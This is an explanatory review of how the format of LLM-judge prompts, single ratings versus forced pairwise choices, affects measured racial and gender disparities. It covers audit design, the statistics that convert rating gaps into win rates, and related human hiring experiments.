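# Rating one at a time or comparing side by side: how the format changes demographic disparities in LLM judgments

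## Two ways of asking a judge, and what a demographic disparity is

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT and Claude, used to evaluate answers from other models, written texts, or people described in documents. The user can ask it to judge each item separately (absolute rating) or to pick the best of several items in one prompt (side-by-side comparison). Some researchers have found judges that rate men and women almost alike one at a time but clearly favour one group when they have to choose between them. Others have found that such gaps vanish, change direction or stay small.

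Developers use LLM judges to score chatbot answers, which would otherwise require paid human evaluators. They also use them to label training data. The judge picks the better of two answers, and the developer trains a model to produce answers like the ones picked. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, also lists uses in document retrieval, content filtering and decision-making. Employers use AI tools to screen job applicants, and nearly every Fortune 500 company uses screening software from one firm, Workday. A class action alleges that Workday's algorithms discriminate against Black applicants, women and older workers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California decided in June 2026 that the firm must answer those claims.

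### One résumé, six questions

Take a résumé for an accounts clerk with six years of experience and a bookkeeping certificate. Print it twice, once under the name Emily Baker and once under Lakisha Baker, and change nothing else. An employer could put the two copies to a judge in any of these ways:

| Format | What the judge receives | A possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | one copy per prompt | Emily 4, Lakisha 4 |
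| Yes/no decision | one copy per prompt | yes to both |
| Pairwise choice, ties allowed | both copies | tie |
| Pairwise choice, ties forbidden | both copies | Emily |
| Ranking, ties allowed | both copies and three other résumés | Emily and Lakisha share second place |
| Ranking, ties forbidden | both copies and three other résumés | Emily second, Lakisha third |

The verdicts are invented, but the same judge, with a slight lean towards Emily, could give all six. The lean is not visible in four of the rows and appears only under forced choice, where the judge may not declare a tie.

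Li and colleagues write judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J receives n candidates and returns a result R. With one candidate the format is pointwise, or absolute rating. With two it is pairwise, and with more it is listwise. The result can be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a selection of the best. The notation separates how many candidates the judge receives from what kind of verdict it returns. These choices are usually linked, but a judge can receive two résumés at once and still give each a score.

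*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of LLM judges, used both formats. It introduced MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. GPT-4 judged the answers by picking the better of two or declaring a tie, and separately by grading single answers from 1 to 10. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes in either format, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (81%). With ties counted, its agreement with the experts was 66% for pairwise choice and 60% for single grading. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one at least 95% of the time, but the verdicts matched only 70% of the time once ties were counted, so the formats differed mostly in whether GPT-4 judged one answer better at all.

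Zheng and colleagues chose single grading for the benchmark's published scores because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pairwise judging still became common, partly because it agrees with human preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, which is that pairwise judging suits what developers most often use a judge for, ranking models and supplying AI feedback for training. Pointwise scoring is still used where a score has to mean something by itself, such as in grading students' work against a rubric, which *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examines.

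### How a prompt signals identity

To test whether a judge treats groups differently, a researcher has to indicate, openly or indirectly, which group each item belongs to, and the classic way is with a name. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, each under either a very White-sounding or a very African American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. According to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, an NBER digest of the experiment, they received about one callback for every 10 résumés, compared with one for every 15 under African American-sounding names.

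Names are an imperfect signal of demographic group. They also hint at education, income and citizenship, and a reader may not recognize the intended group. If a judge doesn't recognize it, the judge will look fair. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), human raters who tried to identify the groups behind a set of names had the most trouble with non-binary names such as Ocean and some Black names such as Jada Williams.

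Researchers therefore often add other cues. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They varied the name and honorific, the pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and a few descriptive words ("decisive" for men, "empathetic" for women). The five models they tested estimated higher salaries for the male versions. A follow-up on 300 of the résumés separated the effects of the cues. Where the name, honorific and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. Anyone comparing disparities across studies needs to check which cues each study used and how many.

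A prompt can also state the group outright. This leaves no doubt about the person's group, but it reveals what is being tested. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares the two approaches. Models' decisions shifted when a cultural name replaced an explicit label, and on most models they shifted in the same direction as when a logic puzzle hid the label.

Kumar, Yunusov and Emami used a less direct method in *Subtle Biases Need Subtler Measures* (2024). They had models write poems, stories and other short texts under instructions such as "You possess an inherent comprehension of being", followed by an identity. In a second prompt, they asked a model to pick the best text. The identity could influence the judge only through its effect on the writing.

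### Why the items should match

Texts written under different identities also differ in other ways, so a judge that prefers one poem may be responding to the identity behind it or to the poem's quality. Researchers can separate the two with matched items, which are the same except for the identity signal. Gao and colleagues built 24,024 pairs of job applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender, and gave one of each pair a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. They showed the model one profile at a time and asked whether to invite the applicant to a phone screen, yes or no. If the yes answers systematically favour one set of names, the names are the cause, along with anything else those names convey. Researchers can use the same model for both profiles because it has no memory of the first when it starts with a fresh context, whereas a human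 recruiter would notice the repeated résumé.

Matching is more awkward when the judge compares résumés side by side. Two résumés that are identical except for the name look like a test, so the judge may treat them as equal. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always declared a tie between identical answers. Similarly, in *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide money among requests for financial help, and the models overwhelmingly split it equally when only the claimants' names differed.

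To get around this, Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, paired two different CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then swapped the names and presented the pair again. Each CV competes once as a man's and once as a woman's, so differences in quality cancel out. Lukk also rotated names across different hardship stories in a balanced design, so that no single prompt was obviously an audit. The rankings in *FAIRE* (2025) are less tightly controlled. The résumés in each group come from different originals with similar qualifications, and the researchers rely on many repetitions to even out the remaining differences.

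A demographic disparity is a difference in verdicts that follows a signal of race, gender or another social identity when the relevant content is equal. The difference has to run in a consistent direction. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) distinguishes directional bias, in which one group comes out ahead, from what it calls symmetric instability, in which the judge describes identical content differently under different names but no group gains overall. Instability is a defect in a judge and can be unfair to individual applicants, but it is not a disparity in this sense. A single forced choice of Emily over Lakisha does not establish a disparity either, because the judge had to choose one of them.

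### Putting a number on it

The usual measure for comparisons is the win rate, the share of comparisons that an item or group wins. Suppose the Emily copy wins 40 of 100 comparisons, the Lakisha copy wins 30, and the judge declares 30 ties. Emily's win rate is 40% if the researcher keeps the ties in the total, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the researcher drops them. Both conventions are in use, so a reported win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted. In a forced choice between two items, an even-handed judge gives each group a win rate of 50%.

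The common measure of disparity in ratings is Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the Emily copies average 4.1, the Lakisha copies average 4.0, and the standard deviation is 0.5, then d is 0.2, which by convention counts as small. For yes/no verdicts, researchers usually report the gap in percentage points between the two groups' rates of yes.

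Rozado collected both kinds of number from the same 22 models and the same CVs. When the models had to choose, they picked the candidate with the woman's name 56.9% of the time. When they rated each CV alone from 1 to 10, the women's advantage was small (d = 0.09), and Rozado calls it negligible.

### What "comparison amplifies disparities" can mean

It is tempting to conclude from Rozado's numbers that comparing made the models more biased. They are also compatible with two more modest claims.

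One is a scale effect, where the same preference looks larger on another scale. Gao and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of their 14 models and the only one with a significant lean towards White names, illustrate this. In 953 of the 24,024 pairs, the model's answer was yes only for the White-named applicant, and in 443 it was yes only for the Black-named one. Over all pairs, that is a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Counting only the pairs in which the two answers differed, the White-named applicant won 68%. Both calculations use the same verdicts but different denominators. (The next section gives the formula that links gaps in ratings to wins.) A scale effect can still do harm, because when an employer has one vacancy and two equal applicants, a faint lean may decide who gets the job.

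A second possibility is that comparison makes an existing preference easier to detect, because whole-number scores can hide small differences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines the probabilities a judge assigns to every possible score, not just the score it prints. On a scale from 1 to 9, the most likely scores for two answers were equal in 17% of cases for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In those tied cases, averaging over the probabilities identified the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, where guessing would give 50%, so the whole-number scores had hidden a preference. Rozado interprets the hiring results similarly, arguing that biases may stay hidden when a model evaluates CVs in isolation. This is consistent with the significance tests, in which all 22 models showed a reliable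 gender gap in their choices but none did in its ratings.

The most important possibility is a judgment effect, in which seeing the items together changes how the judge values them. When Lakisha's résumé is next to Emily's, only the name differs, and the judge may give it weight that it didn't when rating each résumé alone. The effect could also reduce the disparity, if the judge recognises a fairness test and evens out its verdicts. Lukk found that models favoured ethnic minority claimants when rating them individually but penalised some groups when ranking them side by side. This reversal is hard to explain by a scale effect alone, because changing the scale ordinarily changes the size of a gap but not its direction.

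The studies differ in which of these they can show. To isolate a judgment effect, a researcher has to change what the judge receives while keeping what it returns the same. Wang and colleagues describe one suitable format, pairwise scoring, in which the judge receives both texts in one prompt and scores each. If the gap between groups is wider there than when the judge scores the same texts alone, the scale cannot be the reason. Rozado had judges rate single CVs and then choose one CV from a pair. Lukk had them rate single requests and then rank a bundle of requests or divide a sum of money among them. Both designs change whether items appear together and the kind of verdict at the same time. Kumar and colleagues asked their judges only to choose, and Gao and colleagues asked theirs only for a yes or no. Each of these two studies measured a disparity within one format, so it is unknown how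 large it would have been in the other.

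## How a small rating gap becomes a larger gap in wins

To test whether side-by-side comparison made a judge less even-handed, a researcher first has to convert the rating gap into an expected win rate. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces this method to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment.

### Two models of choosing

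Thurstone assumed that a judge's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next. Let μ_A be the judge's average impression of item A. On any one occasion, the impression is X_A = μ_A + ε_A, where ε_A is random noise that averages zero. Item B has its own μ_B, ε_B and X_B. A judge comparing the two picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment, so the item with the lower average sometimes wins.

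In the simplest version of the law, both noise terms are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same standard deviation, σ. The difference X_A − X_B then also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is δ = μ_A − μ_B, the true gap, and its standard deviation is σ√2, because the two variances add up to 2σ². Item A wins whenever the difference is above zero, which gives

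P(A beats B) = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

If σ is the standard deviation of the scores, then δ/σ is Cohen's d, and the formula converts a published d into a win rate. A d of 0.1 gives about 53% wins, and a d of 0.2 gives about 56%. Even a d of 0.8, conventionally considered large, gives only 71%. So with ordinary noise, a small disparity in ratings is still a small disparity in wins.

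Researchers who work with LLM judges more often use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, write it as

P(i beats j) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

where e is the base of natural logarithms and z_i and z_j are the strengths of items i and j. Only the difference in strength matters. Equal items win half the time each, a difference of 0.2 gives the stronger item 55% of wins, and a difference of 1 gives it 73%. The curve has almost the same shape as Thurstone's. In practice researchers usually run the model backwards, starting from a record of wins and losses and estimating the strengths that best explain it.

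Some judges respond more sharply than others to the same gap in strength. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) therefore multiplies the gap by a factor γ_k for each judge k. When γ_k is large, even a modest gap produces decisive preferences, and when it is near zero, the judge chooses almost at random. The factor plays the same role as 1/σ in Thurstone's formula. The win rate under a single judge depends only on the product of the gap and γ_k, so a 76% win rate could come from a large gap and an erratic judge or from a tiny gap and a very consistent one.

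### Why matched items are different

In the calculations with Cohen's d, σ covered all the variation in the scores. Much of that variation usually comes from the items, since some applicants are better qualified than others. Let τ be the standard deviation of quality across items, and let ν be the judge's noise, the standard deviation of its ratings when it rates the same item repeatedly. If quality and noise are independent, σ² = τ² + ν².

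Both parts count when the judge compares a random résumé from one group with a random résumé from the other, because a strong Lakisha résumé will usually beat a weak Emily one even if the judge leans slightly towards Emily. With matched items the quality is the same on both sides and cancels out. Only the judge's own noise remains:

P(A beats B) = Φ(δ / (ν√2))

| Judge's own noise, in points | Wins for A with a gap of 0.05 points | Wins for A with a gap of 0.2 points |
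|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 76% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Within each column, the judge favors one group by the same amount in every row. If scores across résumés have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 0.05-point gap is a Cohen's d of 0.05, which most researchers would call negligible. That effect size is compatible with any win rate from just over 50% to 100%.

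Wang and colleagues' study of the probabilities judges assign to each possible score gives some idea of how noisy a real judge is. On a scale from 1 to 9, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged about 0.8 points when it scored an answer directly and about 0.3 points when it wrote out some reasoning first. With these figures, the formula converts a gap of 0.05 points into about 52% wins in the first case and 55% in the second. The 0.3 figure is probably too low, because it reflects the spread of scores after one line of reasoning, and the judge might write a different one on another run. Researchers can also remove most of the noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. This setting, which Lukk's audit of requests for financial help used, moves a judge towards the bottom row of the table.

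Noise matters most when items are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links unstable pairwise verdicts to the size of the gap between the two items, and argues that the comparisons behind most of the inconsistency often matter least for getting a ranking right. This is reassuring for ranking chatbots, but less so for testing disparities with matched items, because every pair in such a test is close.

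A disparity can also look much larger when the model makes no comparisons. Keita and colleagues collected salary estimates one résumé at a time, and the male versions were ahead by 0.98% to 2.82%. The researchers then ranked the twelve versions of each résumé by salary and averaged the ranks. The six male versions took the top six places. The advantage was much less clear for individual résumés, where the male versions received the top salary only 1.8 to 6.7 percentage points more often. Averaging over nearly 2,500 résumés removed most of the noise, so a gap of 1% or 2% was enough to place every male version above every female one. This is purely a scale effect, since the models rated each version separately.

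### What whole-number scores hide

Rounding can hide a preference even from a researcher with many ratings. Suppose a judge with no noise scores each group A résumé 0.05 points above its matched copy from group B, then rounds to whole numbers, and that true quality is spread evenly along the scale. The two copies get different ratings only when a rounding boundary falls between their unrounded scores. At the 3.5 boundary, this happens when the B copy scores between 3.45 and 3.5, so it rounds down to 3 while the A copy rounds up to 4. Such windows cover 5% of the scale, so about 95% of matched pairs tie and the other 5% differ by a full point in A's favour.

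The mean gap is still 0.05 points, because A is rated one point higher in 5% of pairs and tied in the rest. If the judge has to choose, it picks A every time. The researcher could also get a 100% win rate for A from the single ratings by dropping the tied pairs. Counting each tie as half a win gives 52.5%.

The average rating gap matches the lean in this example only because quality is spread evenly. If every résumé were worth exactly 4.0 to the judge, both copies would always score 4, and no number of ratings would reveal the lean. If every résumé were worth 3.47, all the B copies would score 3 and all the A copies 4, so a lean of 0.05 would produce a rating gap of a full point.

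LLM judges bunch their scores at a few values. When Licht and colleagues had models score political texts from 1 to 9, Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. Licht and colleagues suspect that models learn this in training, and note that in one large collection of training text "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent".

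A finer scale does not always reduce ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 different values. In Wang and colleagues' tests, moving from 9 possible scores to 99 slightly raised the share of ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores, to 20%, and cut Llama-3.1-8B's share by about a third, to 24%. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and then rounding left GPT-4o with only 3% ties on the finer scale.

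Leniency makes the bunching worse, because a judge that rarely uses the lower half of a scale has fewer scores left to tell items apart. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that two judge models gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to answers that people or other judges had rejected in favour of another. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, had GPT-5-mini rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies one at a time. They told it to give the lowest of five ratings to the worst 20%, but it gave that rating to 0.2% and the second-lowest to 3.4%. A disparity among executives the model considers weak would be hard to find in such ratings, because nearly all the executives scored 3 or more.

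In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer alone and by comparing the two side by side. The separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, but GPT-5 declared a tie in only 3.9% of the direct comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied while the reference labels favoured one answer. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of these when it compared the answers directly, and its accuracy on this set was 78.5%. Landesberg concludes that much of the problem was that the scores were too coarse, not that GPT-5 couldn't tell the answers apart. That is plausible, though GPT-5 may also have noticed differences side by side that it had missed when scoring each answer alone. The answers differed in quality, so the result does not show how often tied scores conceal a preference between social groups.

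### What allowing ties does

Thurstone's model can include ties if the judge declares one whenever its two impressions differ by less than some threshold t. For matched items, A then wins with probability Φ((δ − t)/(ν√2)), B wins with probability Φ((−δ − t)/(ν√2)), and otherwise they tie.

With a gap of 0.05 points, noise of 0.05 and a tie threshold of 0.1, A wins 24% of comparisons, B wins 2%, and 74% are ties. If the same judge has to pick a winner, A wins 76% and B wins 24%. Allowing ties therefore cuts A's lead from 52 percentage points to 22. But if the researcher drops the ties, A's win rate rises to 93%, higher than under forced choice.

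How often a model uses the neutral option varies widely with the question. GPT-5 hardly used it for chatbot answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in 11 countries, presenting every pair of countries in both orders. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, it placed some countries above others. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their stated preferences and let them answer that two options were equal or that it depends. They gave one of these answers to 48% to 100% of the questions.

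Khan and colleagues take GPT-4o's neutral answers as a sign that its ranking of countries came from how the question was asked. Their result undermines the claim that the model firmly values some lives above others, but it does not rule out a slight lean. A judge with a small, consistent lean would behave the same way if it answered neutrally unless it saw a large difference between the options. The model's developer may also have trained it to answer such questions neutrally.

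Many researchers present each pair in both orders to guard against position bias, and record a tie if the judge picks a different winner the second time. Some reported ties therefore reflect the effect of order rather than a judgment that the two options are equal. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of judges that assess search results, this rule turned between 24% and 45% of comparisons into ties.

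### Predicting the win rate

Because the formula gives the win rate that the single ratings imply, it also provides a test for separating a scale effect from a judgment effect:

1. Have the judge rate each matched copy alone many times, or record the probability it assigns to every possible score.
2. For each pair, estimate the gap δ and the judge's own noise ν, and calculate the expected win rate. Average these predictions over all the pairs.
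3. Show the judge both copies, ask for a choice on the same criterion, and forbid ties. Use both orders and average the results.
4. Compare the observed win rate with the predicted one.

The researcher can also do the second step without assuming a normal distribution, by drawing one rating of each copy at random many times and finding how often A's rating is higher, counting each tie as half a win. Wang and colleagues use a closely related measure, which they call the probability of superiority.

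Suppose the gap is 0.05 points and the noise is 0.5 points, which predicts that A wins 53% of the forced choices. If A wins 54%, a scale effect is enough to explain the result. If A wins 70%, something else has changed, either the gap, from 0.05 points to about 0.37, or the noise, from 0.5 points to about 0.07. Only a larger gap is clearly a judgment effect, because comparing may just make a judge steadier. For example, a passing leniency may affect both copies equally and cancel out. Thurstone's simplest formula rules this out by assuming that the two noise terms are independent.

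The test needs a lot of data when the gap is small. With noise of 0.5 points, it takes about 770 ratings of each copy to distinguish a gap of 0.05 points from zero at the usual 5% significance level, and more than 1,000 comparisons to distinguish a 53% win rate from 50%.

Rozado's hiring experiment allows a rough version of this calculation. The d of 0.09 in single ratings predicts that candidates with women's names would win 52.5% of choices, but they won 56.9%. The two CVs in each pair were different, so the calculation should include the spread in quality between them, which makes d a more reasonable starting point than it would be for identical CVs. But both CVs were for the same profession, and may have been closer in quality than the overall spread of scores suggests. If the relevant spread was a little over a third of the one used to compute d, the formula would give 56.9%. The excess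 therefore suggests that comparing candidates side by side changed the judgments themselves, but does not establish it.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, collected the right kind of data, though for chatbot answers instead of people. Two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of answers, comparing each pair 50 times and scoring each answer on its own 50 times. For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap in scores was only 0.19 points out of 10, yet repeated comparisons disagreed with the majority verdict just 13% of the time. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can amplify weak or nonexistent preferences. A scale effect could produce the same pattern, since a gap of 0.19 points gives 87% wins if the judge's noise is 0.12 points. The repeated scores for each question would show whether the noise was that low. Yagubyan also found no significant overall difference between the two sets of answers,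 but the judges could still have firm preferences on individual questions if some favored one set and some the other.

### How the test can fail

Rounding is the most serious problem. The noiseless judge that valued group A 0.05 points higher had no judgment effect, by construction. But a researcher who predicted its choices from its whole-number scores, counting ties as half, would expect A to win 52.5% of the time, observe 100%, and report a large judgment effect that does not exist. Using the full distribution of scores reduces this risk, but Licht and colleagues found that larger models often put nearly all the probability on one score, which leaves the average close to a whole number.

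*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how far finer scoring reconciles the two formats. It counted a conflict whenever a judge's single scores and its comparison disagreed, including cases where the scores tied and the comparison did not. With scores from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's verdicts conflicted in 28% of pairs. A 100-point scale, combined with averaging over probabilities, reduced this to 23%. Some of the remaining conflicts arise from how ties are counted, because finer scores are almost never exactly equal and so nearly every pair that the judge calls a tie when comparing now counts as a conflict.

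The test also assumes that the judge applies one underlying scale of value in both formats. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of consistency, whether six models score the same items alike on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement was high for relatively objective tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same, but substantially lower for the quality of chatbot answers and summaries. If changing the numbers on the scale can alter a judge's assessment, a mismatch between ratings and choices may not be caused by seeing two items together.

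Some errors instead hide a judgment effect. If a judge often picks whichever item comes first, averaging both orders pulls the win rate towards 50%. If position decides half the verdicts, a true win rate of 76% becomes 63%. The win rate can also move towards 50% if the judge recognises a fairness test. When Lukk's models divided $10,000 between claimants, the racial gap was $36 if only the names differed and $121 if the stories differed too. An observed win rate below the prediction could therefore mean that the judge is fairer whenever it compares, or only when the comparison looks like a test.

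Rating items together on the same scale used to rate them alone avoids converting ratings into wins. Rilke and Sliwka did this with chief executives. On an ordinary five-point scale, GPT-5-mini's average rating rose from 3.4 when it saw one executive at a time to 3.6 when it rated them in groups of three or five, and the ratings became more spread out. Seeing the executives together must have changed the ratings, though the experiment did not vary race or gender.

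## What experiments on people say about comparing and group bias

Psychologists have found that people value options differently when they see them together than when they see them separately. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the early experiments. Some changed only whether people saw the options together, not the kind of answer they gave, so a scale effect cannot explain their results.

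### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the longer one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary offered more. That last difference was not statistically significant, but the reversal between the two conditions was clear.

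Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that people can judge some attributes only if they have something to compare them with. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. When people see both dictionaries, they can compare the numbers of entries, so they give entries more weight relative to the cover.

Hsee then tested this with hiring, asking 112 students to imagine that they ran a consulting firm and needed a programmer for a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in KY, while the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. The students knew the grading scale from their own university, but most had little idea what counted as a lot of programs. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average salary of $32,700 to the one with better grades and $26,800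 to the one with more experience. Students who saw both offered $31,200 and $33,200, respectively. Seeing the candidates together reversed the students' judgment, from a $5,900 lead for grades to a $2,000 lead for experience, although everyone answered in dollars.

Information about the scale can partly replace a comparison. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate, from 0 to 10, a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw only one score.

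| What the student knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst score is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who knew nothing about the exam hardly distinguished the worst possible score from the best. Those who knew the average score distinguished scores above it from scores below it, but made little distinction between scores on the same side. In another experiment with CD players, the reversal between joint and separate evaluation disappeared once the students knew the range of sound-quality figures on the market.

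The hypothesis suggests that comparing should often reduce group bias. Hsee and colleagues note that attributes with only two values, such as whether an accountant has a licence, are usually easy to judge alone. A name that signals gender is similar, because the reader can understand the signal without seeing a second name. If qualifications are harder to judge alone, they should gain weight relative to gender when an employer sees two candidates. However, the hypothesis assumes that people care about an attribute and know which value is better. This is true of exam scores, but many employers would deny that it is true of race or gender. The hypothesis also gives no reason to expect an improvement with matched items, because identical qualifications cannot help anyone decide.

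Comparing can also change how people combine the parts of a résumé. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found that people average the items in a résumé when they see it alone but add them up when they see it beside another. Adding a mildly impressive job to a résumé that already lists a very impressive one therefore lowers its evaluation when people see it alone and raises it when they compare. Law professors judging candidates for faculty posts showed the effect too. Some audits signal identity with an extra line, such as membership of a cultural association. That line could hurt a candidate who is rated alone and help one who is compared with others, even if the evaluator is indifferent to the group.

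### Similar items and different standards

According to Dedre Gentner and Arthur Markman's theory of structural alignment, people compare two things by matching up their parts, and most easily notice differences between parts that match. A hotel and a motel both have rooms, guests and parking, so it is easy to say that motel guests park outside their rooms. A kitten and a magazine differ in far more ways, but those differences are harder to name. In a 1994 experiment, Gentner and Markman gave people a list of word pairs and a short time to name one difference for as many pairs as they could. People named differences for more of the similar pairs than the dissimilar ones.

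Two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name are very easy to align, so the name should stand out. But the experiment measured which differences people could identify, and a reader can notice a name without giving it any weight.

According to Monica Biernat and Melvin Manis's theory of shifting standards, also from 1994, people may judge a member of a group against what they expect of that group. Someone might describe a woman of 175 cm as tall and a man of the same height as average, while knowing they are equally tall. Words such as "tall" or "very capable" have no fixed standard, unlike measures in centimetres or dollars, which Biernat and Manis call common-rule scales. In their studies, stereotypes showed up more strongly on common-rule scales than on subjective ones, where they could shrink or disappear. A review of more recent work, *Experiments on Labor Market Discrimination*,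 likewise notes that evaluators may apply different standards and expectations to men and women.

Suppose an employer expects less of Black applicants. The employer might rate Lakisha's and Emily's identical résumés 4 each, because Lakisha's is good by the lower standard and Emily's is good by the usual one. If the employer has to choose between them, he or she must apply a single standard to both, and Emily may win. The employer is equally prejudiced in both formats, but the prejudice isn't visible in the ratings. A researcher who used Thurstone's formula to predict wins from these ratings would expect an even split and might mistake Emily's wins for a judgment effect. Shifting standards could even result in a higher rating for Lakisha, if her résumé exceeds the employer's expectations by more than Emily's does.

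### Hiring one candidate or choosing between two

The most direct evidence on format and group bias comes from an experiment in which comparing candidates made employers fairer. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman ran it at Harvard with American college students and reported it in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2016), with the full design in a 2012 working paper. Some students did two rounds of a task, either adding two-digit numbers or finding words in a grid of letters. Men and women did about equally well at both tasks. Other students acted as employers. They saw a person's gender, first-round score and a few details that were the same for everyone, and they knew that the average score was 10. They could hire this person or take someone at random from the pool, and they earned $1 for each answer their employee got right in the second round.

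In the separate condition, an employer saw one man or one woman, who had scored either 9 or 10. In the joint condition, the employer saw a man and a woman, one with a 9 and one with a 10, and could hire either of them or take someone chosen at random.

When employers saw one person, they hired 66% of those whom the stereotype favoured (men for arithmetic, women for words), an advantage over the other gender of about 17 percentage points in the statistical analysis. When they saw two people, they hired the favoured gender 32% of the time and the other gender 31% of the time. Employers who saw two people also made better choices. About 8% of them hired the below-average person, compared with about 51% of employers who saw a below-average person alone.

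The arithmetic task shows how large the change was. The Bradley–Terry model from the previous section extends to three options if each option wins in proportion to its strength, and the separate choices show how strong the man and the woman were relative to a random employee. If those strengths had stayed the same in the joint condition, the man would have won most often:

| Option in the arithmetic task | Hired when shown alone | Expected share with both shown | Actual share with both shown |
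|---|---|---|---|
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 51% | 3% |
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 22% | 57% |
| Random employee | – | 27% | 40% |

At least under this model, changing from a two-way to a three-way choice would not produce nearly so large a difference. Employers must have valued the same two people differently when they saw them together.

The effect on the stereotype is less clear. In the joint condition, Bohnet and colleagues always paired a candidate who scored 9 with one who scored 10, and the higher scorer was sometimes the man and sometimes the woman. An employer who always hired the higher scorer would therefore treat the genders equally on average, even if they would have hired the man in every tie. Without tied pairs, we cannot distinguish an employer who has no stereotype from one who uses it only to break ties.

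Scores clearly mattered more in the joint condition, but the evidence that gender mattered less is weaker. The drop in gender's influence was significant only at the 10% level, and it was no longer significant when the analysis also allowed the weight of scores to change.

A smaller experiment tested whether employers preferred not to hire women for arithmetic or men for words, regardless of expected performance. Another 110 employers saw one person's second-round score, which determined the employer's pay, so they didn't have to predict performance. They hired 41% of the women and 35% of the men for arithmetic, and 56% of the women and 55% of the men for words. This suggests that employers in the main experiment used gender to guess how well someone would do next. Comparing candidates might reduce bias less when an employer dislikes a group, because a better guess about performance would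 not remove the dislike.

Bohnet and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. Comparing may make people think more deliberately, or they may learn something about the groups from the additional candidate. For example, an employer who sees a woman outscore a man at arithmetic has a reason to doubt the stereotype. If the second explanation is right, a pair in which the man scores higher should do less to weaken the stereotype and might reinforce it. The evaluability hypothesis also fits the result, but imperfectly, because employers already knew that the average was 10, which should have helped them judge a 9 without a comparison.

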